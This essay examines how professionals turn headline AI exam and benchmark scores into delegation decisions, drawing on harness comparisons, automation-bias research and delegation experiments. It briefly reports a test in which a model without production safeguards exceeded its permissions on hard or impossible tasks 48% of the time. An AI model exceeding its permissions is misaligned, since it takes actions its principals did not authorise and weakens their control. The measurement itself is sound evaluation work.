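# How Professionals Use Headline AI Scores to Decide What to Delegate

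## Headline scores, delegation and reliance

Lawyers, doctors and financial analysts often learn what an AI system can do from one published result, such as passing the bar exam or answering every question correctly on a medical licensing test. A single result offered as a summary of what the system can do is a headline capability. Suppose a lawyer has read that a model scored 99% on a legal exam, and a client wants a summary of a supplier contract by the evening. The lawyer has to decide whether to give the job to the model and, if so, whether to read the contract as well. The exam score has some bearing on that decision, but the lawyer needs to know the model's task-level reliability, meaning how often its summaries of similar contracts are acceptable under the conditions in which the lawyer will use it.

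Overreliance is following an AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Engineers and psychologists studied both errors for decades in pilots, ship crews and factory operators before people could consult language models.

### What a score leaves out

An exam-style benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, often taken from a professional exam or closely modeled on one. The score is the share of questions the system gets right. It is useful for comparing two models on the same questions, but it is a weaker guide to how well a model will do everyday work, partly because the mix of tasks differs.

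In a hypothetical exam, 90% of the questions test recall of rules and 10% ask the candidate to apply the rules to a messy set of facts. A model that gets 99% of the recall questions and 70% of the application questions right scores 96%. For a lawyer whose work is 20% recall and 80% application, the same model's reliability is about 76%. Readers easily miss this difference because exams are a decent guide to human candidates, and people tend to assume that what is hard or easy for a person is hard or easy for an AI, a habit known as human projection.

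An exam also counts every wrong answer the same, though a missed termination date does a client far more damage than a clumsy sentence. Figures that specifically measure errors can be hard to interpret too. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave a hallucination rate (how often the model makes things up) of 4.2%, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 51% on its own knowledge benchmark. TNW's technology news report *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives both numbers. They differ partly because Artificial Analysis looks only at questions the model can't answer correctly and counts how often it guesses instead of declining. Two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW could not find even the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

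A score applies to one model at one level of effort, and professionals may be using a different model or level. In the same launch post, a cybersecurity score for OpenAI's smaller model, Sol, came from a reasoning level that the company does not sell. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing results for its Llama 4 model from an internal build that the public could not use.

### One model, two scores

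The remaining omission is the test setup, and ARC-AGI-3 shows how much it can matter. The nonprofit ARC Prize launched this benchmark in March 2026. It consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, not professional exam questions, and a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. It is useful here because ARC Prize runs the same model in two harnesses and publishes both results. A harness is the software around a model that determines what tools the model has and what it remembers between moves.

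Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, scored 70.3% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% with a "provider adapter". The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available.

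An earlier experiment, reported in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), shows why memory makes such a difference. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to figure out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Retaining the reasoning and condensing the history raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

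Both of Astra's figures are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms. OpenAI recommends tests that use its own settings because those settings match how its models run in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. That's a fair point for a lawyer who works in ChatGPT, but one who reaches the same model through a legal vendor's product uses a third harness, which neither figure covers.

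Even the ranking of models depends on the setup. The leaderboard in ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100.00% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, but Faisal reports that Fable leads Astra by 81.2% to 70.3% in the standard harness. The percentages measure how efficiently a model plays compared with a human baseline, not how many answers it gets right, so a score of 100% does not mean the model is never wrong. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

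Details like these are often lost when a score is repeated. GPT-6 Astra, the September model, scored 99.9% with the adapter and 62.7% without it. The comparison that circulated was between the 99.9% and the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the standard harness. TNW acknowledged that its launch coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the difference in setup. The like-for-like scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

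The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, placed the 99.9% puzzle score near an assurance that "you can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment." OpenAI based that assurance on a separate test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and Astra never did. A hurried reader could easily assume that the assurance was based on the puzzle score.

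ARC Prize itself cautioned that the games have fixed, closed-ended rules and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. Mowshowitz (2026) found in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the November model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. A lawyer handing it a contract would run into that weakness well before the limits of its puzzle-solving.

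### Handing over and asking

Our lawyer could consult the model without delegating to it. In consultation, the AI supplies information or suggestions and the person still makes the decision, as when the lawyer asks which clauses in supplier contracts usually cause trouble and then reads the contract with the answer in mind. Delegation is letting the AI's output stand as one's own work or decision, with or without a check. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish the two by who holds authority over the decision. In practice, consultation can turn into delegation, for example when a lawyer asks only for ideas but later pastes in the first one.

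Biswas and colleagues also tested what drives delegation. They gave 240 people a simulated AI with scripted answers and a fixed accuracy on each of three tasks: grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. On every trial, participants either accepted the AI's output or acted alone. Their choice depended mainly on how accurate they thought the AI was, and less on how confident they were in themselves. Participants revised their beliefs as they saw results, but only about half as fast as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, prescribes. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next.

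If people delegate based on their beliefs about an AI, and those beliefs change slowly, a misleading first impression can do damage for some time. The experiment's participants learned from watching the AI at work, so it doesn't show that headline scores create such impressions. Its accept-or-reject choice is also simpler than most professional drafting, which involves many small edits. The researchers reply that accepting or dismissing a suggestion is already the basic step in coding and writing assistants. That seems right for those products, but less so for a long legal memo.

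### Trust, calibration and automation bias

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the observable act of following the machine. Beliefs about a system shape trust, and trust shapes the intention to rely on it, but whether people act on that intention also depends on their workload, their self-confidence and the effort of switching the system on. A doctor may distrust a tool and follow it anyway at the end of a long shift, and another may trust it and never open it because logging in takes too long, so a survey about trust would give the wrong idea of what either doctor does.

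Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also distinguish resolution and specificity. Resolution is how well differences in trust reflect differences in capability, so someone who trusts an 80% reliable system about as much as a 99% reliable one has poor resolution. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. A headline score encourages the least specific kind of trust because it gives one number for everything the system does and does not show when that number has gone out of date.

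Lee and See also say that trust can rest on a system's performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers had in mind. An exam result is evidence only of performance, and the reader did not see that performance. It is rather like reputation or gossip about a new colleague, which they count among the sources of initial trust. Trust with a single basis tends to be volatile, so one embarrassing mistake may push someone who has read only the headline from overtrust to distrust.

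Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its terms for the resulting behaviour. Misuse is overreliance, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people working with it, which would cover a firm that buys a tool because of its exam score and then cuts the time for review. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, summed up the research as showing that operators often both underuse automated aids and rely on them too much.

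Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output instead of searching and checking for oneself. It produces errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, when they act on wrong output even though better evidence was available. One of Lee and See's examples fits the first type. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. A doctor would make an error of commission by dropping a correct diagnosis because the software suggests another. Trials of doctors working with AI advice now measure how often doctors do this.

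Gullibility is a poor explanation for this. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, participants who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while those who scored low caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the specific machine, though they treat this as a question for further study.

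Parasuraman and Riley trace much of disuse to false alarms, which multiply when designers forget how rare the target is. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 citations, of which 20 are bad. It flags 18 of the 20, a 90% detection rate that would look excellent in a headline, but it also flags 10% of the 980 good ones, which makes 98 false alarms. About five of every six warnings are then false, and a busy lawyer will soon stop reading them.

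### When a check is worth its cost

*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse (2002)* attributes both misuse and disuse partly to people misjudging how much the automated and manual options are worth to them. A simple calculation shows what the lawyer should compare.

Let p be the model's reliability on the task and L the loss from an error that nobody catches. Delegating without a check costs, on average, (1 − p)L per task. A check costs v in time whether or not there is anything to find, and it catches a share d of the errors. Delegating with a check therefore costs v + (1 − p)(1 − d)L: the price of checking plus the damage from errors that slip through. Both formulas assume that fixing an error, once someone has caught it, is free. Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

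1 − p > v / (dL).

Suppose an uncaught error in the contract summary costs $5,000, a check costs $100 of the lawyer's time, and the check catches 90% of errors. The threshold for checking is then an error rate of about 2.2% (100 / 4,500).

| Reliability on the task | Average cost without a check | Average cost with a check |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | $50 | $105 |
| 97.8% (the threshold) | $111 | $111 |
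| 90% | $500 | $150 |
| 80% | $1,000 | $200 |

The lawyer is right to skip the check if the model is 99% reliable, but the 99% is an exam score. If the model is 80% reliable on contracts like this one, a lawyer who trusts the exam score and skips the check loses an average of $800 per contract. A lawyer who thinks a 99% reliable model is only 80% reliable, and so checks its work, wastes $55. Refusing to use the model can cost more than that. If writing the summary by hand takes $600 of the lawyer's time, using even the 80% model and checking its work saves $400.

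Including the cost of repairs changes these figures only modestly. If each caught error costs $500 to fix, the threshold rises to about 2.5%, and the checked cost at 80% reliability rises from $200 to $290. The size of the loss, L, matters far more. With $50,000 at stake, the threshold falls to 0.22%, so even a model that is truly 99% reliable needs a check. Exam scores don't measure L, which depends on the client and the case.

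The detection rate is the least trustworthy number, because it depends partly on the person checking. Fluent, plausible errors are harder to spot than garbled ones, and someone who expects no errors reads faster. A headline score can therefore do harm even when the lawyer checks the work. If trust in the 99% score cuts the lawyer's detection rate from 90% to 45%, checked delegation at 80% reliability costs $650 instead of $200.

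Skipping checks also removes the evidence that would correct the mistake. The 99% the lawyer was told is stated accuracy. Observed accuracy, which the lawyer sees in use, comes mostly from checking, because an unchecked error goes unnoticed until it does damage, perhaps years later in the case of a contract. As a rule of thumb, n outputs in a row without an error support, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 3/n. To get under the 2.2% threshold, the lawyer would need to carefully check about 135 summaries in a row, all of contracts like the current one, and find no errors.

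## How people generalize from an exam pass to other tasks

Few lawyers will check 135 contract summaries before trusting a model, so most have to infer its reliability from other evidence, such as an exam pass. An exam pass is persuasive because people who pass a hard exam can usually do simpler tasks in the same field. Someone who can answer hard questions about contract law can almost certainly find the termination date in a contract, and clients don't test newly qualified lawyers on that before hiring them.

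In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) formally modeled the everyday reasoning people use to infer ability from success and failure, and tested whether people apply it to machines. In the model, each candidate has a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As tasks get harder, weak candidates' success rates fall proportionally faster than those of strong candidates. Success on a hard task is therefore strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Most modern standardized tests rely on similar assumptions to estimate a student's proficiency.

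Human projection comes in when someone applies the model to an AI. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person perceives as

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty,

where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, the person treats the AI as one more human candidate.

### What one pass does to a belief

Suppose a lawyer thinks a model is equally likely to have high or low ability. A high-ability model passes the exam with probability 0.9 and correctly completes a routine task, such as summarizing a contract, with probability 0.99. For a low-ability model, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.8. The table shows how a single observation changes the lawyer's expectations under Bayes' rule.

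| What the lawyer observes | Belief in high ability | Expected success on routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 89.5% |
| The model passes the exam | 90% | 97.1% |
| The model does one routine task correctly | 55.3% | 90.5% |
| The model fails the exam | 10% | 81.9% |
| The model gets one routine task wrong | 4.8% | 80.9% |

Learning that the model passed the exam raises the lawyer's confidence in its routine work more than watching it do one routine task. Seeing about ten correct summaries in a row would have the same effect as the exam pass.

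The lawyer applied Bayes' rule correctly but used four probabilities that describe human candidates. The lawyer expects about 3 errors in every 100 summaries, but would get 20 if the model gets 80% of summaries right whether or not it can pass the exam. With the costs in the earlier example, checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 2.2%, so the lawyer would still check after one exam pass. After a pass on a second, independent exam, the lawyer would expect an error rate of 1.2% and stop checking.

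### Predicting ChatGPT's math answers

To see whether people reason this way, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school math test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They defined a question's difficulty as the share of adults who got it wrong. They tested the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5, which is very old by current standards. It answered about 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and missed close to one question in five at every level of difficulty.

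Researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions about ChatGPT and 222 others for predictions about a randomly chosen person. The first group expected ChatGPT to get 80% of questions right on average, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest. People can be right about an AI's overall score and still trust it too much on easy work and too little on hard work.

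Participants expected success to fall with difficulty only about half as steeply for ChatGPT as for people. This could happen even if they fully assumed that what is hard for people is hard for ChatGPT, because they also thought ChatGPT was better at math in general. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about humans, expected human success fell nearly as gradually as it did for ChatGPT.

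In a second step, participants predicted how ChatGPT would do on a hard question, saw how it had done on another question, and revised their prediction. The fitted slopes imply that success on a hard question raised the prediction about 13 percentage points more than success on an easy one, and that failure on an easy question lowered it about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

This experiment didn't quite test how people generalize from an exam pass to routine work. Participants always predicted performance on a hard question, because they already expected near-perfect results on easy ones. As Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge, success on a hard question may have counted for more partly because that question resembled the one participants were predicting. The results for failures are clearer evidence for the model, since resemblance would have pushed them in the opposite direction.

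### All or nothing

Projection should also affect what people delegate. If an AI beats humans at one kind of task, someone who projects fully concludes that it has more ability and must beat them at other kinds too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that such a person can never settle on using AI for only one of two tasks, even when that is the best policy. The person can always settle on not using AI at all, because people who don't use it see no evidence that could correct a low opinion of it.

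The researchers tested this with 60 delegation decisions, again using the math questions. Half of the problems were at grade-school level, where humans succeeded 78% of the time, and half were at high-school level, where humans succeeded 23% of the time. The AI succeeded 66% of the time at both levels. Participants gave each problem to either a human or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. At the end, they decided who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the grade-school problems to humans and the high-school problems to the AI.

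For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan," which had a humanlike logo and displayed its answers as if typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box," and the instructions didn't describe it in human terms. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. Fewer people made the best choice in the Morgan group (55%) than in the black-box group (73%).

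A humanlike presentation made overreliance more common, but more than half of each group still ended up using the AI for some problems and not others, which full projection rules out. Most participants either projected only partly or learned from the feedback. The groups were small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the black-box presentation also reduced full adoption but didn't lead to better choices, apparently because participants misjudged which problems people find hard. To fix this, the problems in the second sample were labeled by school level.

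Giving the AI all of the last 20 problems would yield 13.2 correct answers on average, not far below the 14.4 from the best split. Someone who never used the AI would get 10.1.

### Odd mistakes

An absurd error can make people more likely to reject an AI that is usually right. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a question the user didn't ask.

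In one experiment, 905 current or expecting parents saw five real exchanges, three with useful answers and two with useless ones. For half of the parents, the useless answers were misunderstandings a person might plausibly have, such as responding to a question about car seat brands with advice on where to install the seat. The other half saw equally useless but stranger answers, such as a discussion of baby food brands.

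Belief in the accuracy of the chatbot Dewey fell 80% more among parents who saw the strange answers. Of these parents, 39% chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of them had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others, though these were only about 6 and 15 people.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks reduce reliance more than errors on hard ones. In the experiment, 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool made one, three or five errors, either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five.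 Errors on easy diagrams lowered bids by only about a cent more than errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

Easy errors did lower participants' ratings of how much AI helps them more than other errors did, so this may be another case where people's attitudes don't match their behavior. Participants had also seen ten results and a summary of them before they bid, which probably matters. Projection may have its largest effect when people have little other information, as when they have read only one headline.

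### Which tasks people connect

When a model succeeds at one task, people change their expectations of only some other tasks. If they believed in a single ability, they would change their expectations of all of them. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalizing between questions from 79 tasks. Most of the tasks came from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, and the rest from a set of reasoning problems meant to be hard for language models. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer one question correctly, saw its answer to another question, and revised their estimate.

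For most random pairs of questions, seeing how one was answered didn't change people's expectations about the other. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model on people's responses to predict when their expectations would change. It predicts, for example, that a wrong answer in chemistry will affect expectations about a question on metabolism, but that a right answer about a TV sitcom won't affect expectations about arithmetic. People would probably connect a bar exam with a contract summary because both are "law," even though the summary may depend more on careful reading than on legal knowledge.

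A more capable model can do worse in practice if people wrongly infer from its success on one task that it can do another. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second scores at least as well on any fixed test. But a user who sees it solve multivariable problems may give it all three kinds of work. If the three are equally common, the second model gets 67% of its assignments right, while the first, which the user trusts only with arithmetic, gets 100%.

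To see whether this happens with real models, they combined eight models' answers with predictions of what people would believe about them. A model scores higher when people would believe its right answers and doubt its wrong ones. Wrong answers count more when a user needs to be more certain before relying on the model. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) for a user who needs to be 50% sure, but the worst (0.379) for one who needs to be 99% sure, behind much smaller models such as Alpaca (0.392).

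Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can induce false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but Alpaca's advantage over the larger GPT-4 is tiny. At the 99% threshold, the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about a model's wrong answers, which is about 38% for GPT-4 and 39% for Alpaca. People would trust both models' errors far too much. The score also leaves out how often each model errs, and GPT-4 could answer more questions correctly, so its users might still be better off. And because the beliefs are predictions from short interactions, the result doesn't show what people do after months with one model.

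### How long an impression lasts

In their 7,200-trial delegation experiment, Biswas and colleagues also measured how much people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy carry over from one task to the next. The simulated AI was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about images, and participants did the tasks in varying orders. A belief about the AI's accuracy that was 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next, although the tasks had little in common. Once the analysis accounted for participants' beliefs about the earlier task, the AI's actual accuracy on that task made no further difference.

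Some of this carryover could reflect differences in how optimistic people are. The 3-point estimate is probably the safer figure because it comes from an analysis that gives each participant a personal baseline.

Participants revised their expectations about half as much as Bayes' rule prescribes, even though they saw the correct answer after every trial. Suppose our lawyer expects 97% reliability and gives that expectation the same weight as evidence from ten earlier summaries. The lawyer then checks ten new summaries and finds errors in two. Bayes' rule would lower the expectation to 88.5%, but a lawyer who revises it half as much would still expect about 93%.

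When people's belief was 10 points higher, their odds of handing the next item to the AI were roughly 20% higher. Slow learning can help by keeping people from abandoning a good tool after one bad answer.

### When a pass is good evidence

Projecting from human performance to an AI's can be reasonable. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that most users know very little about how an AI works, and that human performance is a natural starting point. Learning about each task separately would avoid false connections between tasks but take much longer. Which approach is better depends on how closely the AI's strengths follow human patterns.

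In the worked example, the pass raised the lawyer's estimated probability of high ability by 40 percentage points, and high-ability candidates do 19 points better on routine tasks than low-ability ones. Multiplying the two gives the 7.6-point rise in expected success. A pass is little evidence of success on routine tasks if weak models can pass the exam too, or if strong and weak models do the routine work equally well. For example, if training on old exam papers lets a low-ability model pass 80% of the time instead of 10%, a pass raises expected routine success from 89.5% to only 90.1%.

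An exam pass is good evidence about work that closely resembles the exam, such as answering a self-contained legal question, as long as the exam questions were new to the model and a lawyer uses the same model and setup. It is much weaker evidence about how the model will handle a 60-page contract with a missing schedule. Even similar tasks can surprise users. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that small changes in phrasing, length or formatting can flip a model's performance in ways that are hard to predict.

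However, scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is a good argument for generalizing from an exam pass. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one common factor explains 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, well above the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. By this measure, success on one hard test predicts a model's other scores better than it would a person's.

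Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in different categories. But it warns that including models released years apart inflates correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. The correlations are therefore less useful to a lawyer choosing between two current models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also identifies a smaller, borderline-significant second factor that separates models good at agentic work from those good at vision and math. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, however, scores on a coding benchmark and a hard knowledge benchmark were almost unrelated.

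A high correlation between exam scores and task performance doesn't guarantee that a model is reliable at the task. If three models score 80%, 90% and 99% on an exam and get 60%, 70% and 79% of contract summaries right, the correlation is perfect. The model with the highest exam score is also the best at summaries, but it still gets about one in five wrong. Benchmarks closer to the job may help with ranking models. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) describes a comparison of ten models in which occupation-specific benchmarks usually matched or beat general ones at predicting scores on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

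These pooled correlations don't show whether abilities are more closely linked in newer models than in older ones. There is some evidence on a related question, whether models increasingly struggle where people do. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing computer code. The correlation with human accuracy was 0.30 to 0.47 for models trained to reason and almost zero for the others. On ARC-AGI-1, an early version of the ARC puzzle benchmark, *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found that people's errors were harder to distinguish from stronger models' errors than from weaker models' errors. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found, across 38 models, that the errors of more capable models more often matched known human fallacies.

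Projection is thus probably less misleading now than it was with ChatGPT 3.5, whose errors were unrelated to human difficulty. But with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.47, many model errors could still surprise people, and a model that resembles people on one kind of puzzle may not resemble them in legal work. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, from Google DeepMind, reported in mid-2025 that leading models could solve well-known hard puzzles but tended to fail trivial versions of them, apparently because they had memorized the originals. Models have improved a great deal since then, but memorization is still a reason to be careful with exams whose past papers are online.

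### Would experts do the same?

The participants in all of these experiments were recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research studies. They predicted or delegated small tasks for small payments, with no client or patient to answer to. None of the experiments gave lawyers or doctors an AI's exam result and measured how well they then expected it to do routine work. Experiments that give people an accuracy figure mostly measure how it changes their reliance on the AI for the same task.

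Professional expertise could weaken projection, because a lawyer can recognize a bad summary that a layperson would accept, and does similar work often enough to learn where a model fails. But projection depends on a sense of what people find hard, and lawyers have a strong one for legal work. They remember the bar exam as difficult and think of summarizing a contract as a junior's job, so they may find it even more natural to infer that a model that passes the exam can summarize a contract. In one experiment, management consultants did worse with GPT-4 than without it on a task outside its competence, which suggests that high qualifications are not enough to prevent such mistakes.

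Experience with AI, as distinct from expertise in law or medicine, has mixed effects. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found signs that errors on easy tasks mattered more to people who rarely or never follow AI-related content. Biswas and colleagues found that people with higher AI literacy initially expected higher accuracy from the AI. A lawyer who follows AI news closely may therefore be less put off by a mistake on an easy task, but also more inclined to trust a new model before seeing its work.

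## What professionals weigh when they choose an AI tool

In September 2026, OpenEvidence, whose AI answers clinicians' questions with citations to the medical literature, announced a perfect score on a benchmark of medical licensing questions. At the same time, it unveiled three new models that are free to US clinicians (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). If more doctors signed up afterward, the increase wouldn't show whether the score or the price attracted them. Colleagues' recommendations, an employer's approval, worries about liability, the citations, the time saved and their own tests of the tool could also have influenced them.

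### Separating quality from price

Researchers can separate such influences with a discrete choice experiment, in which participants choose repeatedly between imaginary products that differ in the same few features. The researchers mix the features so that, for example, high quality comes with a low price about as often as with a high one. If people still choose the high-quality products more often, price can't be the explanation.

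Von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, ran a choice experiment with 114 German radiologists in 2020 and 2021. Each radiologist saw ten pairs of AI tools and could pick one tool from each pair or neither. The tools differed in supplier, task, quality, time saved and price per scan. For diagnostic tools, "same" quality meant finding what the radiologist would find, and "better" meant finding anomalies that the radiologist would miss even after a long look.

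Their statistical model assigns points to each feature and adds them up. If tool A has V_A points and tool B has V_B, the chance that a radiologist picks A over B is

1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B)).

Radiologists would pay an estimated €5.16 more per scan for a tool that saves 50% of the time instead of 10%, and €3.02 more for one with better quality. These estimates come from dividing the points each feature adds to a tool's appeal (0.83 for the larger time saving and 0.48 for better quality) by the 0.16 points that each extra euro subtracts.

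The table starts with the least attractive tool, which makes MRI scans 10% faster, doesn't improve the images and costs €9 per scan. Each row changes one feature and gives the chance, calculated from the published estimates, that a radiologist would choose the tool over no tool.

| Change to the least attractive tool | Chance of taking it |
|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| Better quality | 35% |
| Routine diagnosis instead of faster scanning | 39% |
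| 50% time saving instead of 10% | 43% |
| €3 per scan instead of €9 | 46% |

Von Wedel and Hagist also report how much each feature contributed to the choices: 38% for time saved, 32% for the task, 22% for quality and 8% for the supplier, whose effect was not statistically significant. These weights leave out price, which ranks first at 31% when it is included, while quality drops to 15%.

The radiologists in the study were weighing time savings against extra quality in tools that were already at least as good as they were. The researchers had planned to include a "worse" quality level, but dropped it because the experts who tested the design avoided any tool that had it, whatever its other features. The results therefore don't show that radiologists would accept a less accurate tool to save time. Participants also had a financial reason to value speed, since they wrote an average of 43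 reports a day and most worked in outpatient practices, which Germany pays by volume.

The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited through mailing lists, which may have attracted radiologists who were already interested in AI. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so its tools were specialized image readers, not systems that can attempt almost any task.

### Accuracy is not the same as an exam score

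Accuracy mattered more in other choice experiments. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies in *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* and found that effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 settings. However, most of the studies asked patients or the public, and effectiveness came first in only three of the seven that included health professionals. The way people and the AI work together came first in two, the presentation of results in one, and speed in the German study. Among 362 clinicians in Ghana, effectiveness was the least important feature.

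Part of the variation comes from how researchers design the choices. A feature looks more important when its best and worst versions are further apart. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an experiment in which accuracy ranged from 60% to 100%, while the time to a diagnosis varied by only half an hour. Similarly, if every leading medical tool on the market scored between 97% and 100% on an exam, the score would have little influence on which one doctors chose, even if they cared about accuracy most.

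These experiments mostly provide evidence about accuracy in general. "Effectiveness" usually means something like diagnostic accuracy on the job, and the review's categories don't include exam or benchmark scores. An exam score would affect these choices only to the extent that a professional treats it as a sign of accuracy at work. The experiments on human projection suggest that many people would, but they don't show how much a doctor would value a higher score.

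A choice experiment could test whether doctors value an AI tool's exam score only as a sign of how accurate the tool would be on their own cases. It would give each imaginary tool both an exam score and an accuracy rate on cases like the doctor's own. If the exam score still affected choices, doctors would be valuing it for some other reason, perhaps because a well-known result is easier to defend to a hospital committee. An experiment that showed only the exam score couldn't distinguish doctors who valued it for such a reason from those who used it to estimate accuracy.

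### Stated reasons and actual use

Doctors say accuracy is one of their main concerns about AI. Doximity, a professional network for doctors that markets its own AI tools, surveyed more than 3,000 physicians. Healthcare Dive reported that over 70% named accuracy and reliability as a top barrier to adopting AI, and nearly half named legal and regulatory uncertainty. Yet the share who used AI in their practice rose from 47% to 63% in less than a year.

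Doctors can worry about accuracy and still decide a tool is worth using. The most common uses in the survey were searching the literature and drafting notes from recorded conversations, and a doctor can check the results of both before acting on them. Nearly 70% said a lighter administrative workload excited them most about AI, which fits the German radiologists' interest in saving time.

Adoption figures depend heavily on who is asked and when. Sermo, another doctors' network, reports in *How OpenEvidence AI is transforming clinical decision-making* that 60% of respondents to an undated poll had only vaguely heard of OpenEvidence and 37% had not heard of it at all. datadrivenmed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* cites a 2026 survey at one large urban academic hospital, where 51.9% of hospitalists (doctors who treat inpatients) used it. Neither survey gives a good estimate for doctors in general.

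*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes a study in which finance professionals ranked accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explained their order. The researchers used the rankings to prompt discussion and avoided statistical tests because the sample was small and selected for the purpose. A ranking can't show how much accuracy a bank would give up for easier compliance, but compliance belongs on the list because a very accurate tool may still be unusable if it breaks the bank's rules.

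Some people give little weight to any AI recommendation. In interviews across several fields, *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025) found that decision-makers often put their professional experience first. One participant said that personal stories and past experience usually sway people more. If so, a colleague's account of a tool that caught a missed diagnosis may persuade a doctor more than an exam score. Another participant used AI for brainstorming but believed in writing everything personally, so a better score is unlikely to change that person's mind.

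Lawyers may not have the same priorities as doctors. A lawyer answers to the court for every citation in a filing, so liability could matter more to a lawyer than to a doctor looking up a drug interaction.

Usage records avoid the problems of self-reporting but don't show why professionals choose a tool. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues studied 952,008 US clinicians who used OpenEvidence between January 2024 and June 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and notes that three of the researchers work for OpenEvidence. About a third of physicians' questions concerned treatment, and fewer than one in seven concerned diagnosis. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field.

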